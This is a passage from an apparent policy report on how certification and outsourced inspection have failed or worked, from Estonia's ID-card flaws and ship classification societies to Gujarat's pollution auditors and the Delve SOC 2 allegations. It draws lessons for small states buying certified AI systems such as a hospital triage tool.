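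Estonia's Information System Authority explains that the country could suspend its digital certificates and restore service after an update, whereas other countries had to revoke theirs. Cardholders with a computer and a card reader could install the update at home until the end of March 2018, according to the Authority's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*. Estonia already had the remote-update system because it had once used it to replace wrongly coded certificates, but the system was not ready for hundreds of thousands of cards at once.

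The update also depended on the chip's support for elliptic-curve cryptography, a different method that the flaw did not affect. Cybernetica reports that the experts considered longer RSA keys but rejected them, partly because the chip could not generate 3,072-bit keys. Estonia's phone-based identity system had moved to elliptic curves some years before, so most of the country's software could already handle them. The Information System Authority says the damage would have been much worse if the card had held only one cryptographic library.

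Without the update, Estonia would have had to choose a new chip, program and certify a new card, and hand it out through a limited number of police service points. Cybernetica estimates this would have taken at least a year. Close to 5,000 public and private services used the card, and most no longer had an acceptable paper alternative.

The experts were local. Cybernetica is an Estonian company, and the Information System Authority led the development of the update. *Key Factors in Coping with Large-Scale Security Vulnerabilities in the eID Field* (Lips, Pappel and colleagues, 2018), a study of the crisis team's experience, lists cooperation between government and business among the things that helped, along with technical factors, crisis management and good documentation. The experts also had to choose the replacement method before the researchers published their paper, so they could not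 simply follow someone else's instructions.

Most small states have neither a national cybersecurity authority of this size nor a company that can rewrite a smart card's software. Estonia had spent fifteen years building a digital state by then, but it still depended on a foreign university to find the flaw. The Information System Authority recommends that governments pool their influence when they buy and certify technology, but admits that governments cannot fully solve problems in products they only buy. If the island hospital rents its triage tool from a foreign seller, only the seller can repair it.

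### The keys that came from outside the card

A second fault in the same cards came to light in 2018. Estonian rules required each card to create its private key on the chip, so that no one else could have a copy. Gemalto had generated the keys of more than 70,000 cards on other equipment and copied them in, according to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*, a newspaper report. Anyone who had kept those keys could have signed for the owners without the card or the PIN, according to ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, an official notice. Officials knew of no misuse, and Gemalto denied wrongdoing. About 12,500 of the affected cards were still in use by then.

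Arnis Paršovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, found the fault. His *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* describes how he detected it from the national directory, where some public keys lacked properties that the chips should have given them. Harrik, a journalist for the Estonian publication Novaator, reports that security audits had missed the practice for five years. Paršovs told Harrik that the certification of the card platforms had been "just a formality", which let the companies introduce new platforms quickly but also let flaws through.

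Margus Arm of the Information System Authority replied that such audits are not meant to remove every risk. Arm said they check whether an organisation meets its requirements and cannot find a fault in the requirements themselves. This describes audits fairly but doesn't quite answer Paršovs, because the rule about creating keys on the chip was sound and the manufacturer had broken it. PIP's auditors had missed a similar breach, though in that case the evidence was in purchase records they had visited the factory to check.

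Outsiders found both Estonian faults by studying public keys. A triage tool produces no such public data, so a researcher looking for a pattern in its mistakes would need patient records from a hospital or an account with the seller, and a contract might forbid publishing the results. Governments can also keep flaws secret. Harrik reports that Estonian officials discovered a fault in 2012 that affected every card issued in 2011 and withheld the details from the public. Arm said this fault was less serious because an attacker needed the physical card.

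### Other certified products that failed

In September 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, published an attack called EUCLEAK on Infineon's elliptic-curve software. The time taken by one step of the calculation varied slightly with a secret number. Roche could recover that number, and from it the private key, by measuring the electromagnetic signals from an opened chip for a few minutes. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest Common Criteria levels.

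The attack requires physical possession of the device and equipment costing about €11,000, so it threatens far fewer people than ROCA did. But the failure to catch the flaw is harder to excuse, because laboratories specialise in finding such leaks. BSI's 2012 report had also listed protections against a closely related technique, measuring a chip's power use, among the features of the elliptic-curve software. Estonia had repaired its cards after ROCA by moving them to elliptic curves on an Infineon chip. Those cards were valid for five years and had expired by 2024, so Estonia did not have to repair them again.

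Infineon had already corrected its software when Roche published, but as far as NinjaLab knew, the corrected version had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A buyer that insisted on certified software would therefore have had to keep the flawed version for longer. A small state could face the same choice between a certified version and a corrected one if the seller of a triage tool fixed a dangerous error before its notified body had assessed the new version.

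An earlier failure involved the terminals where shoppers insert their bank cards and type their PINs. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge showed that they could read card details and PINs by tapping the connection between card and terminal in two widely used models that had passed security evaluations. In one model, a bent paperclip was enough to tap it. The terminals had tamper sensors that mostly worked but did not protect that connection.

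In *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012), Murdoch, Mike Bond and Anderson returned to payment terminals, which British banks had described as "Common Criteria evaluated". Laboratories had evaluated the terminals privately, without the national agency that normally checks their work, and the evaluation reports were confidential. A purchasing officer in a small state could easily take "evaluated" to mean "certified".

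These cases made the news because somebody found a flaw, so they can't show how often certified products fail. Researchers at Masaryk University tried to study this more systematically in *sec-certs* (2023), a project that used software to read tens of thousands of certification documents and match the products against an American database of known vulnerabilities. Matyáš says the project collected more than 4,000 Common Criteria certificates and more than 3,000 under FIPS 140, a standard the American government uses for cryptographic products. The project found serious flaws, including some that expose private keys, in products certified at high assurance levels.

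It also tested how easily someone could trace a flaw through the certificates. The Austrian incident report of June 2017 named two German certificates, but neither was for the chip in Estonia's card. When the researchers followed references from those two, they reached 127 certificates. A search for the version number of the flawed RSA software found 282. An official who checked only the certificates connected to the Austrian report could therefore have missed more than half of the certificates that mentioned the software. The project began in 2020, too late to help Estonia, but officials in any country can now use its search tool for free.

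The project's software matches products to vulnerabilities automatically, so its figures may include products that are not affected. For example, a certificate may mention flawed software even though the product never uses the faulty function. Researchers also examine popular security chips more closely than obscure ones, so a long list of vulnerabilities may partly reflect closer scrutiny.

### What evaluation does find

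The laboratories in the Estonian case did extensive work. In Germany, the evaluators repeated Infineon's tests with different equipment and settings, added tests of their own, inspected the chip's layout in both the design files and the finished product, and tried to break into the chip with and without physical tampering. An ordinary buyer could do none of this, and a buyer in a small state probably could not even obtain the design files.

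The public rarely hears about the flaws that evaluators find, because makers can fix them before the product goes on sale. A list of failures therefore makes evaluation look worse than it is. *sec-certs* also found that products meeting certain security requirements had fewer and less severe vulnerabilities on average. This suggests that some parts of an evaluation are useful, although stronger companies may choose those requirements more often. Insurance data also show fewer claims from firms certified under Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic protections.

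Estonia's record supports a moderate view. Paršovs, who has criticised the card's certification more than most, told Harrik that the card had served the country remarkably well, with few documented cases of abuse. Thieves found it easier to trick people who used phone-based identity systems. Matyáš credits the ROCA episode with bringing closer scrutiny of key generation during certification, so later buyers benefited from the flaw Estonia had to repair.

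BSI gave no warranty, and ANSSI stated that certification does not guarantee a product free of exploitable weaknesses. The agencies probably could not honestly have promised more, because an evaluator can test only for attacks that somebody has thought of. For buyers who needed current results, BSI recommended a fresh assessment at regular intervals, for example every year. It left buyers to decide when an old evaluation was no longer good enough and to ask the certificate's sponsor, in this case Infineon, for a new one.

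Matyáš considers the Common Criteria well suited to products that stay the same for years, such as smart cards, and generally unsuitable for cloud software that is updated daily. Estonia's chips were a favourable case because the product was fixed, the report was public and the maker knew about the flaw for seven months. A triage tool that runs on its seller's servers may change several times in that time.

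## How have small states fared when private firms inspected in their name?

Small states choose their own inspectors in shipping, whereas Estonia did not choose the agencies that certified its identity card. Malta, the Bahamas, the Marshall Islands, Panama and Liberia have some of the largest ship registers in the world, and all five authorise private companies, mostly foreign, to inspect ships and sign safety certificates in the state's name. Panama and Liberia are too populous to count as small states by the usual threshold, but they delegate for much the same reason as the Marshall Islands, which has about 40,000 people and a fleet of several thousand ships. From the 1980s, dozens of poorer countries also paid private firms to check imports before they left the exporting country.

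### How a flag state delegates

Every merchant ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it flies. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the flag state must have a qualified surveyor examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards. Open registers accept ships whose owners have no other connection with the country. The state earns fees, and the owner usually gets lower taxes and more freedom to hire a foreign crew.

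The surveyors come from classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register in London, DNV in Norway and RINA in Genoa. The oldest began in the eighteenth century by grading ships for insurers. A society writes technical rules for hulls and machinery and gives a "class" certificate to a ship that meets them. Since its surveyors already worked in ports worldwide, governments asked them to check their own safety rules as well. After one visit, a society may sign a class certificate in its own name and a safety certificate on behalf of a state such as Panama.

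SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, allows states to delegate inspections to private classification societies. The Court of Justice of the European Union sets out the terms in *LG and Others v Rina SpA* (2020). A state that delegates must give the society power to require repairs. If an owner does not repair an unsafe ship, the society should withdraw the certificate and tell the state at once. The state must also "fully guarantee the completeness and efficiency of the inspection and survey", so it remains responsible under the treaty even if its officials never see the work.

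A shipowner picks a classification society from those the flag state recognises, and pays it. An owner who dislikes one society's demands can switch to another, although the larger societies have rules meant to stop owners from switching to escape overdue repairs.

Liberia and the Marshall Islands delegate even more, with private companies in Virginia running their ship registers. Several open registers also send their own inspectors to check ships that a classification society has already surveyed, and registration fees help to pay for this. A small state that imports AI products has no similar income from the sellers.

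### Three ships

| Ship | Flag | Society | Did a court hold the society liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Erika*, 1999 | Malta | RINA | Yes, in France |
| *Prestige*, 2002 | Bahamas | American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) | No, in the United States |
| *Al Salam Boccaccio 98*, 2006 | Panama | RINA | Yes, in Italy, at first instance |

The *Erika*, an ageing oil tanker registered in Malta, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Less than three weeks earlier, a surveyor from the Italian inspection firm RINA had found corrosion in its tanks but let it sail, with closer measurements due by the end of January. A Paris court convicted RINA of pollution in 2008, along with the ship's owner, its manager and Total, the oil company that had chartered it. France's highest court confirmed the convictions in 2012, and the damages came to about €200 million.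 RINA had claimed the immunity that Malta would have had as a state, but the French judges held that it had given up any such protection by taking part in the case for years before claiming it.

Spain had less success when it sued ABS in New York for about $1 billion over the *Prestige*, which began to break up off Galicia in November 2002 and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of oil. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected the claim because Spain had too little evidence that ABS had been reckless. The court did not decide whether a classification society owes a coastal state any duty. Spanish courts held the captain, the owner and the owner's insurer liable.

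The third case lasted much longer. In 1999, a Panamanian company with entirely Egyptian capital bought the Italian ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio 98*. The ferry sank in the Red Sea on the night of 2 February 2006 while crossing from Saudi Arabia to Egypt with about 1,400 people on board, mostly migrant workers and pilgrims. The Italian Supreme Court of Cassation's *Judgment No 28180-20* (2020) puts the death toll at 1,097.

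A fire started in a trailer full of luggage in the ferry's garage. The water the crew used to fight it drained poorly, and the ferry began to lean to starboard. To bring it upright, the captain filled ballast tanks on the port side. On most ships the air vents of these tanks open over the sea, but on this one they opened into the garage. The overflow added to the flooding, and the ferry capsized.

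Relatives and survivors sued RINA in Genoa. RINA replied that it had acted for Panama and shared Panama's immunity from foreign courts. IISTL's *Classification societies are commercial* (2020) points out that the owners had chosen and paid RINA. If the immunity argument had succeeded, the plaintiffs would have needed another defendant or another court, and RINA's lawyers did try to move the case to Panama.

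In May 2020 the CJEU ruled that a claim for damages against a private certifier is an ordinary civil matter, even if the certifier was working for a foreign state. Delegation alone does not turn a survey into an exercise of state power. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment in Case C-641/18* (2020), the certifier, RINA, could claim immunity only for work that exercised Panama's public powers. The Italian Supreme Court then let the families sue in Italy. That decision was expected to affect similar cases worldwide, according to Lloyd's List's *Compensation claim against Rina can be heard, Italian Supreme Court rules*.

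Under the ruling, an EU-based certifier appointed by a small state's law to examine AI systems could not escape a lawsuit in the EU merely because of that appointment. Courts outside the EU do not have to follow the CJEU.

The Genoa court filed its judgment on 17 September 2026, more than twenty years after the sinking. inforMARE's *Naufragio dell'Al Salam Boccaccio '98, RINA responsabile secondo il tribunale di Genova* (2026) gives the court's reasons. The judge found that RINA had never properly flagged the dangerous vents in the ship's technical documents or imposed an operating restriction because of them. The officers' emergency manual lacked basic instructions for a leaning ship.

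The Egyptian crew could not read the documents on board, which were all in Italian. International safety-management rules forbid issuing a ship's certificate without verifying that the crew has information in a language it understands. The judge called RINA's negligence the main cause of the sinking and listed 22 further failings.

RINA strongly disagrees. It says two technical investigations, one by the flag state, and several criminal and administrative proceedings traced the disaster to the owner and the captain. An appeal court might also give RINA a smaller share of the blame. When court-appointed experts reported in 2024, the families' own press release, *Al Salam Boccaccio 98 2006 Sinking* (2024), described the experts' finding as "contributory negligence".

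The judgment awards about 700 relatives more than €60 million, a fifth of what their lawyers had asked for. Families who had received nothing before get €100,000 to €150,000 each, according to Puente de Mando's *RINA Ordered to Pay Over €60 Million for 1,071 Deaths* (2026), which gives a slightly lower death toll. The shipowner's earlier payments in Egypt had given women half as much as men in the same family position, and the court ordered RINA to make up the difference. *Disastro traghetto Boccaccio, non risarcite 1.097 vittime* (Moizo and Sansa, 2026) reported that RINA had still not paid in late November.

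As with notified bodies for breast implants, victims' chances depended heavily on which country's court heard their claims. None of these courts ordered a flag state to pay, despite the guarantee in SOLAS. The people harmed were mostly French, Spanish and Egyptian, so voters in Malta, the Bahamas and Panama had little reason to press for stricter surveys. A small state that relies on AI certificates has a stronger incentive to demand strict inspection, because its own patients bear the risk.

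### Inspectors in the ports

In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground in Brittany. Four years later, without waiting for flag states to improve, fourteen European maritime authorities began inspecting foreign ships in their ports under a shared agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU). The agreement now has 28 members, including Malta, Cyprus, Iceland, Estonia and Montenegro, though Russia's membership is suspended.

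An inspector boards the ship, checks its certificates and condition, and records anything wrong as a deficiency. The inspector detains an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it, and a ship that keeps failing can lose access to every port in the region. According to Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found deficiencies in 60% of them. They detained ships 688 times, a rate of 4.18%, and banned ships 19 times.

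The Paris MoU ranks flags by their detentions over three years. It allows a flag a detention rate of 7%, with a margin for chance. For a flag with N inspections, the margin produces two limits:

0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

A flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed an upper limit, on the white list if they fall below a lower limit, and on the grey list if they fall in between. European inspectors examined Belizean ships 259 times from 2023 to 2025, and the upper limit for that many inspections is 25 detentions. They detained Belizean ships 35 times, so Belize is on the black list.

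| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | 299 | 0 | 0% | White |
| Isle of Man | 362 | 6 | 1.7% | White |
| Bahamas | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% | White |
| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Barbados | 957 | 39 | 4.1% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
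| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| St Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11.3% | Black |
| Vanuatu | 339 | 48 | 14.2% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |

Malta's record is almost the same as the United Kingdom's, and the Cayman Islands, which has decided that it is too small for an AI regulator, has the best record of any flag. A very small place that delegates inspection to private firms can therefore have a good safety record, but it can also have a terrible one, as the last three rows show.

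The figures reflect the kinds of ships each flag attracts as well as the quality of the state's supervision. The Cayman register has many yachts, and inspectors detained only 2.3% of commercial yachts in 2025, compared with 6.8% of general cargo ships. The Cayman Islands and the Isle of Man also have British backing in maritime matters. Still, a state can decide which ships to admit and which classification societies to trust. Panama returned to the white list in July 2026 after a concerted effort to purge its register of substandard ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU “White List”*.

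The International Chamber of Shipping, an industry body, reached similar results. In its latest table, summarised in MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), the five largest open registers each had at most one potentially negative mark on 19 criteria. The Chamber represents shipowners, who use these flags, but its criteria include port inspectors' statistics.

The Paris MoU also ranks the societies. When a ship has a fault serious enough for detention, the inspector decides whether the society that certified it was partly responsible. The societies' totals for 2025 add up to only about a hundred such cases among 688 detentions. Inspectors do not hold a society responsible when, for example, the fault could have developed after its last visit.

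RINA is in the top category, with 25 such detentions in 6,878 inspections over three years. But in 2025 inspectors attributed about ten times as many serious faults per certificate to RINA as to DNV. RINA had 46 faults and 23,909 certificates in the data, while DNV had 10 faults and 53,064 certificates. The lowest category contains the Bulgarian Register of Shipping, the Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping and a group of very small societies that the Paris MoU counts together.

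IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* explains that the societies' results feed into each ship's risk profile, which helps determine how often inspectors board it. An owner who chooses a lax society to save on repairs can therefore expect more inspections and delays. Owners still pay the surveyor, but this gives them a reason to want a strict one.

Asia-Pacific ports run a similar system and carried out 35,546 inspections of 19,980 ships in 2025, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. The Tokyo MoU credits inspections with a falling accident rate, which correlates strongly with detentions. Ships, navigation equipment and training have also improved, so the correlation cannot show how much of the fall is due to inspections.

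Port inspection also has gaps. The Paris MoU warns that a growing number of ships, some of them probably substandard, pass its members' coasts without entering a port. Others use false flags or forged certificates. The MoU's detention rate has stayed above pre-pandemic levels for several years, and its analysts have found no single cause.

### Governments that hired their own inspectors

A different kind of delegation developed in customs. Importers often understated the value of their goods to pay less duty, sometimes bribing the officials who should have caught them, so governments hired foreign firms such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and Cotecna to carry out pre-shipment inspection. Before the goods left the exporting country, the firm's staff checked their quantity, type and value and wrote a report that customs officers at home could compare with the importer's declaration. The firms typically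 charged around 1% of the value of the goods.

In *Integrity for Hire* (*Journal of Law and Economics*, 2008), the economist Dean Yang compared changes in tax revenue in countries that introduced these inspection programmes with changes elsewhere over the same years. Revenue from import duties rose sharply after a programme began, while revenue from other taxes hardly changed. A general improvement in tax collection would probably have raised both.

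Yang also looked for signs of fraud in trade statistics. If France reports exporting $100 million of goods to a country that records only $70 million of imports from France, some goods were probably undeclared or undervalued. These gaps narrowed once inspections began, and importers seemed to misclassify fewer goods. Over the first five years, the extra duty collected was about 2.6 times the cost of the inspection programmes.

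However, governments chose when to hire inspectors, and some may have done so as part of a wider customs reform. Yang's comparison with other taxes cannot rule that out, since such a reform would also increase revenue from import duties but not from other taxes.

Studies of individual countries found less consistent effects. In *Import-Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption* (2006), José Anson, Olivier Cadot and Marcelo Olarreaga estimated that inspection reduced fraud in the Philippines, increased it in Argentina and made no significant difference in Indonesia. In their theoretical model, inspection can either reduce or increase fraud, because it changes what importers and corrupt officials can gain by working together.

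Even the Philippine success may have been partial. In *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (2008), Yang studied a reform there that extended inspection to smaller shipments from some countries. Importers stopped splitting their goods into small consignments but sent more through duty-exempt export zones. The shift to these zones amounted to 2.7% of all imports from the affected countries, and Yang could not rule out that total evasion had stayed the same.

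The inspection firm worked for the government rather than the importer whose goods it checked. The government received the full report, set the terms of the work and could replace the firm. Some governments recovered the fee from importers, but importers, unlike shipowners, could not shop around for a lenient inspector. The island hospital, by contrast, sees only the documents that the triage tool's seller chooses to send.

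Hiring inspectors also gave government officials an opportunity for corruption. In the 1990s, investigators in Pakistan and Switzerland alleged that SGS and Cotecna had paid commissions to associates of the prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, for inspection contracts. Bhutto denied it, and no conviction stood. Even honest inspections were of little use if customs officers ignored the reports.

World Trade Organization rules in force since 2017 bar members from requiring preshipment inspections to value or classify goods for customs. Some countries now require product safety checks before shipment instead. Under Kenya's scheme, for example, private firms appointed by the government test goods against Kenyan standards, but the exporter pays.

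### What AI certification lacks

AI systems have no equivalent of port inspection. An inspector in Rotterdam can board a Panamanian ship without asking Panama, and the owner loses money every day the ship is held there. If the island hospital's triage tool runs on servers abroad, no official on the island can examine the model. The health ministry might be able to tell the hospital to stop using the tool, but the seller could keep selling it elsewhere, and the next country would have no shared record to check.

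The EU's market-surveillance authorities will have the power to demand documents and order unsafe AI systems off the European market. No international agreement gives small states outside the EU a part in that work, whereas the Paris MoU gives Montenegro a part in ship inspections.

No one publishes a record of each AI certifier's failures. Buyers can look up an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on IAF CertSearch, but they can't use it to find out how often the issuer's clients have sold faulty systems. Public collections of AI incidents rely largely on press reports and do not routinely name the company that certified the system. A shipowner can compare RINA with DNV in a few minutes, but a purchasing officer choosing between two certified triage tools has no comparable figures for their certifiers.

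A small state could not produce these figures alone. The Paris MoU leaves a flag off its lists if it has had fewer than 30 inspections in three years, because that is too few to judge it by. The island would have the same problem, since it has only one hospital and one clinic, and both use the same tool.

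## Does it matter that the certified firm pays the certifier?

Governments hired pre-shipment inspectors, but TÜV Rheinland and RINA took their fees from the companies they assessed, as AI certifiers do. The obvious danger is capture, where a certifier's judgement comes to favour the interests of the companies it assesses.

### How the fee can bend a judgement

Suppose the seller of the triage tool wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It gets quotes from several certifiers and compares them on price, speed and perhaps how much trouble they gave other companies. The Munich certifier wins the contract and will earn fees for the first audit, the yearly visits and, if the seller stays, the reassessment after three years.

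The auditor notices that the seller has no proper record of how it tested the tool on patients over 80, and must decide whether this is a major failure, which would delay the certificate, or a minor one. The seller has customers waiting and hopes for a minor one. If the auditor is too strict, the seller can hire another certifier. Even without a bribe, the auditor can settle each doubtful point in the seller's favour and still feel honest.

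The certifier may have other business with the client. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a certifier to sell advice on setting up a management system, though general training courses are allowed. If a related company has given the advice, the usual safeguard is to wait two years before certifying that client, which helps only if somebody notices that the two companies are related.

Competition between certifiers can lower standards even if no auditor changes a judgement under pressure. If clients prefer lenient certifiers, strict ones will lose business to them.

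The patients who would suffer from a wrong ranking are not parties to this contract, and the island's health ministry is even further removed from it. The seller can dismiss the certifier, the accreditation body can suspend it, and a court can order it to pay damages. The ministry can do none of this, and it may never learn which other certifiers the seller approached first.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

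The best evidence on whether honest professionals resist all these pressures comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the regulator. The court foresaw the conflict of interest and added safeguards. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator recertified the teams every two years and could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

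The safeguards did not work. The regulator, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new scheme, in which each factory had to accept an auditor the researchers had picked by lot. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced, typically about ten days later, to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers'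 earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also made surprise checks at factories under the old system, where the auditors did not know that anyone might repeat their work. These auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% were over it.

| | Old system | New scheme |
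|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How far the auditors' pass rate exceeded the engineers', all pollutants | 29 points | about 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors went beyond rounding down and reported figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. The new scheme removed about four-fifths of the false passes, though the first row shows that some auditors kept inventing convenient readings.

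Some firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported passes about 18 percentage points less often at the factories that had not chosen and paid them. So the difference wasn't just a result of the new scheme attracting more honest firms, although the firms may have sent different people to the two groups of factories.

Factories under the new scheme also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, but the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above it. The average effect also partly reflects a few extremely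 high readings under the old system. Capping these reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody repeated the readings, a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor. And if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples, even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to skip them.

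### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other industries or countries. Gujarat's starting point was unusually bad, since everybody involved already distrusted the reports. A certifier in Munich may already have higher standards, so changing who pays should not be expected to remove four-fifths of the errors in AI certificates.

Pollution is also easier to check than AI. The engineers could measure the same chimney with the same instruments and compare the readings. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit ends in a judgement about whether procedures are adequate, and two honest teams could disagree. Product tests are closer to the Gujarat case. A second laboratory could run the triage tool on the same patient records and count the mistakes, probably at less cost than sending engineers up a chimney. But it would have to test the same version, and a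 seller that updates its software every week would have changed it within the ten days the engineers typically took.

The regulator's power mattered at least as much as the measurements. It could strike off auditors and punish factories, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off utilities to about one factory in ten. Factories cleaned up because an honest report could now cost them money. If an honest audit of the triage tool found a serious fault, the island's ministry could warn the hospital, but it could not fine the seller or discipline the certifier.

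Part of the result should still carry over. The Gujarat auditors were qualified, licensed and subject to rotation, yet they reported what their clients wanted when the clients chose and paid them. AI certifiers meet similar formal conditions. The regulator also gave most audit reports only a formal review, much as a purchasing officer might file an ISO certificate without reading it. If the regulator or buyer doesn't use the report, neither the client nor the auditor gains much from a proper audit.

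### The Delve affair

The accusations against Delve also involve a price too low to pay for the work. Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for audits under SOC 2, ISO 27001 and other frameworks. Two students, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, left MIT in 2023 to build it, and it reached a valuation of $300 million. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused it of fraud. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, describes the author as a former client writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver.

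The accusations draw on a leaked spreadsheet that gave access to hundreds of clients' audit reports. According to *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a summary by the security research firm IANS, a text analysis found nearly identical wording in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type 2 reports contained the same conclusion with the same word missing.

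DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, makes the more serious allegations that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review, gave clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and sent more than 99% of its recent clients to two audit firms that simply approved the results.

DeepDelver's account of being a Delve client shows what can motivate a buyer. Delve first asked for $15,000. When the client company mentioned a competitor, Delve lowered the price to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour security test included. Delve also told the company that none of its clients had ever failed an audit. DeepDelver admits that the company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them.

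Delve denies the allegations. It says that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that customers can choose their auditors. It describes the material it gave clients as standard templates, and Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, an article in the business magazine Inc., reports that Delve also attributed the similarities between reports to templates. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", and Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context, according to The Tech.

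Templates could explain much of the repetition, because the opinion in a SOC 2 report follows a set form and auditors with hundreds of small software companies as clients will reuse their descriptions. Templates are a weaker explanation for conclusions that came before the evidence, if that claim is true. Even then, an auditor might have checked a pre-written draft carefully before signing it. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the reports alone, although the reports exist to inform them.

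The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, has removed it from its directory, a move Kocalar described as "parting ways". Sherry reports that several well-known customers, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to rival services. Chio (2026), whose company sells software for checking suppliers, wrote in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the allegations were still unproven in late May. Chio also wrote that at least one listed company had reportedly cited a Delve-related report in filings to the American securities regulator. Corporate security teams were asking suppliers with such reports for independent verification.

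The AICPA, the professional body for accountants, did not pass judgement but said it would act against its members if the auditors turned out to have broken professional standards, lacked a licence or avoided the profession's quality reviews, according to *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*, a blog post by the software company Lema. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports that the AICPA has also told the accountants who carry out those reviews to look for the risks that come with large volumes of SOC 2 work.

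If the account of the two audit firms is correct, they were under more pressure than an ordinary client could apply, because an auditor that offends a software company supplying most of its clients could lose nearly all its business. A buyer on the island would not have seen any of this. The island hospital has only one report, and noticing the repeated wording required comparing hundreds.

### The case for letting the client pay

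Defenders of the system argue that certifiers have a long-term reason to be strict, because a certificate should lose its value if the certifier's clients keep selling faulty products. This incentive works only if buyers can tell strict certifiers from lenient ones. In Gujarat, the factories themselves chose their auditors, and a reputation for leniency brought in business.

Credit-rating agencies had much more valuable reputations to protect, but before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to securities built on risky mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues point out that a bank denied a top rating by one agency could try another. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

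Accreditation is meant to catch poor certifiers that customers cannot identify themselves. An accreditation body can read a certifier's files, send someone to observe an audit and suspend the accreditation. But Gujarat's auditors also had an overseer that could disqualify them. An accreditation assessor mostly checks whether the certifier followed its procedures, whereas Gujarat's engineers went back and measured the smoke again.

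SOC 2 auditors are instead reviewed by fellow accountants, every three years for firms in the AICPA's programme, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Lema argues that a new firm can therefore sell reports for some time before anyone examines its work. The gap is real, though Lema has a commercial interest in people doubting auditors.

The threat of a lawsuit may make some certifiers more careful. But the PIP litigation has lasted well over ten years, and the first judgment against RINA over the Red Sea ferry took twenty, so neither could have done much to deter the staff who signed the certificates. A certifier can also reduce its legal risk by narrowing the scope of its certificate or lengthening the disclaimer, neither of which makes the product safer.

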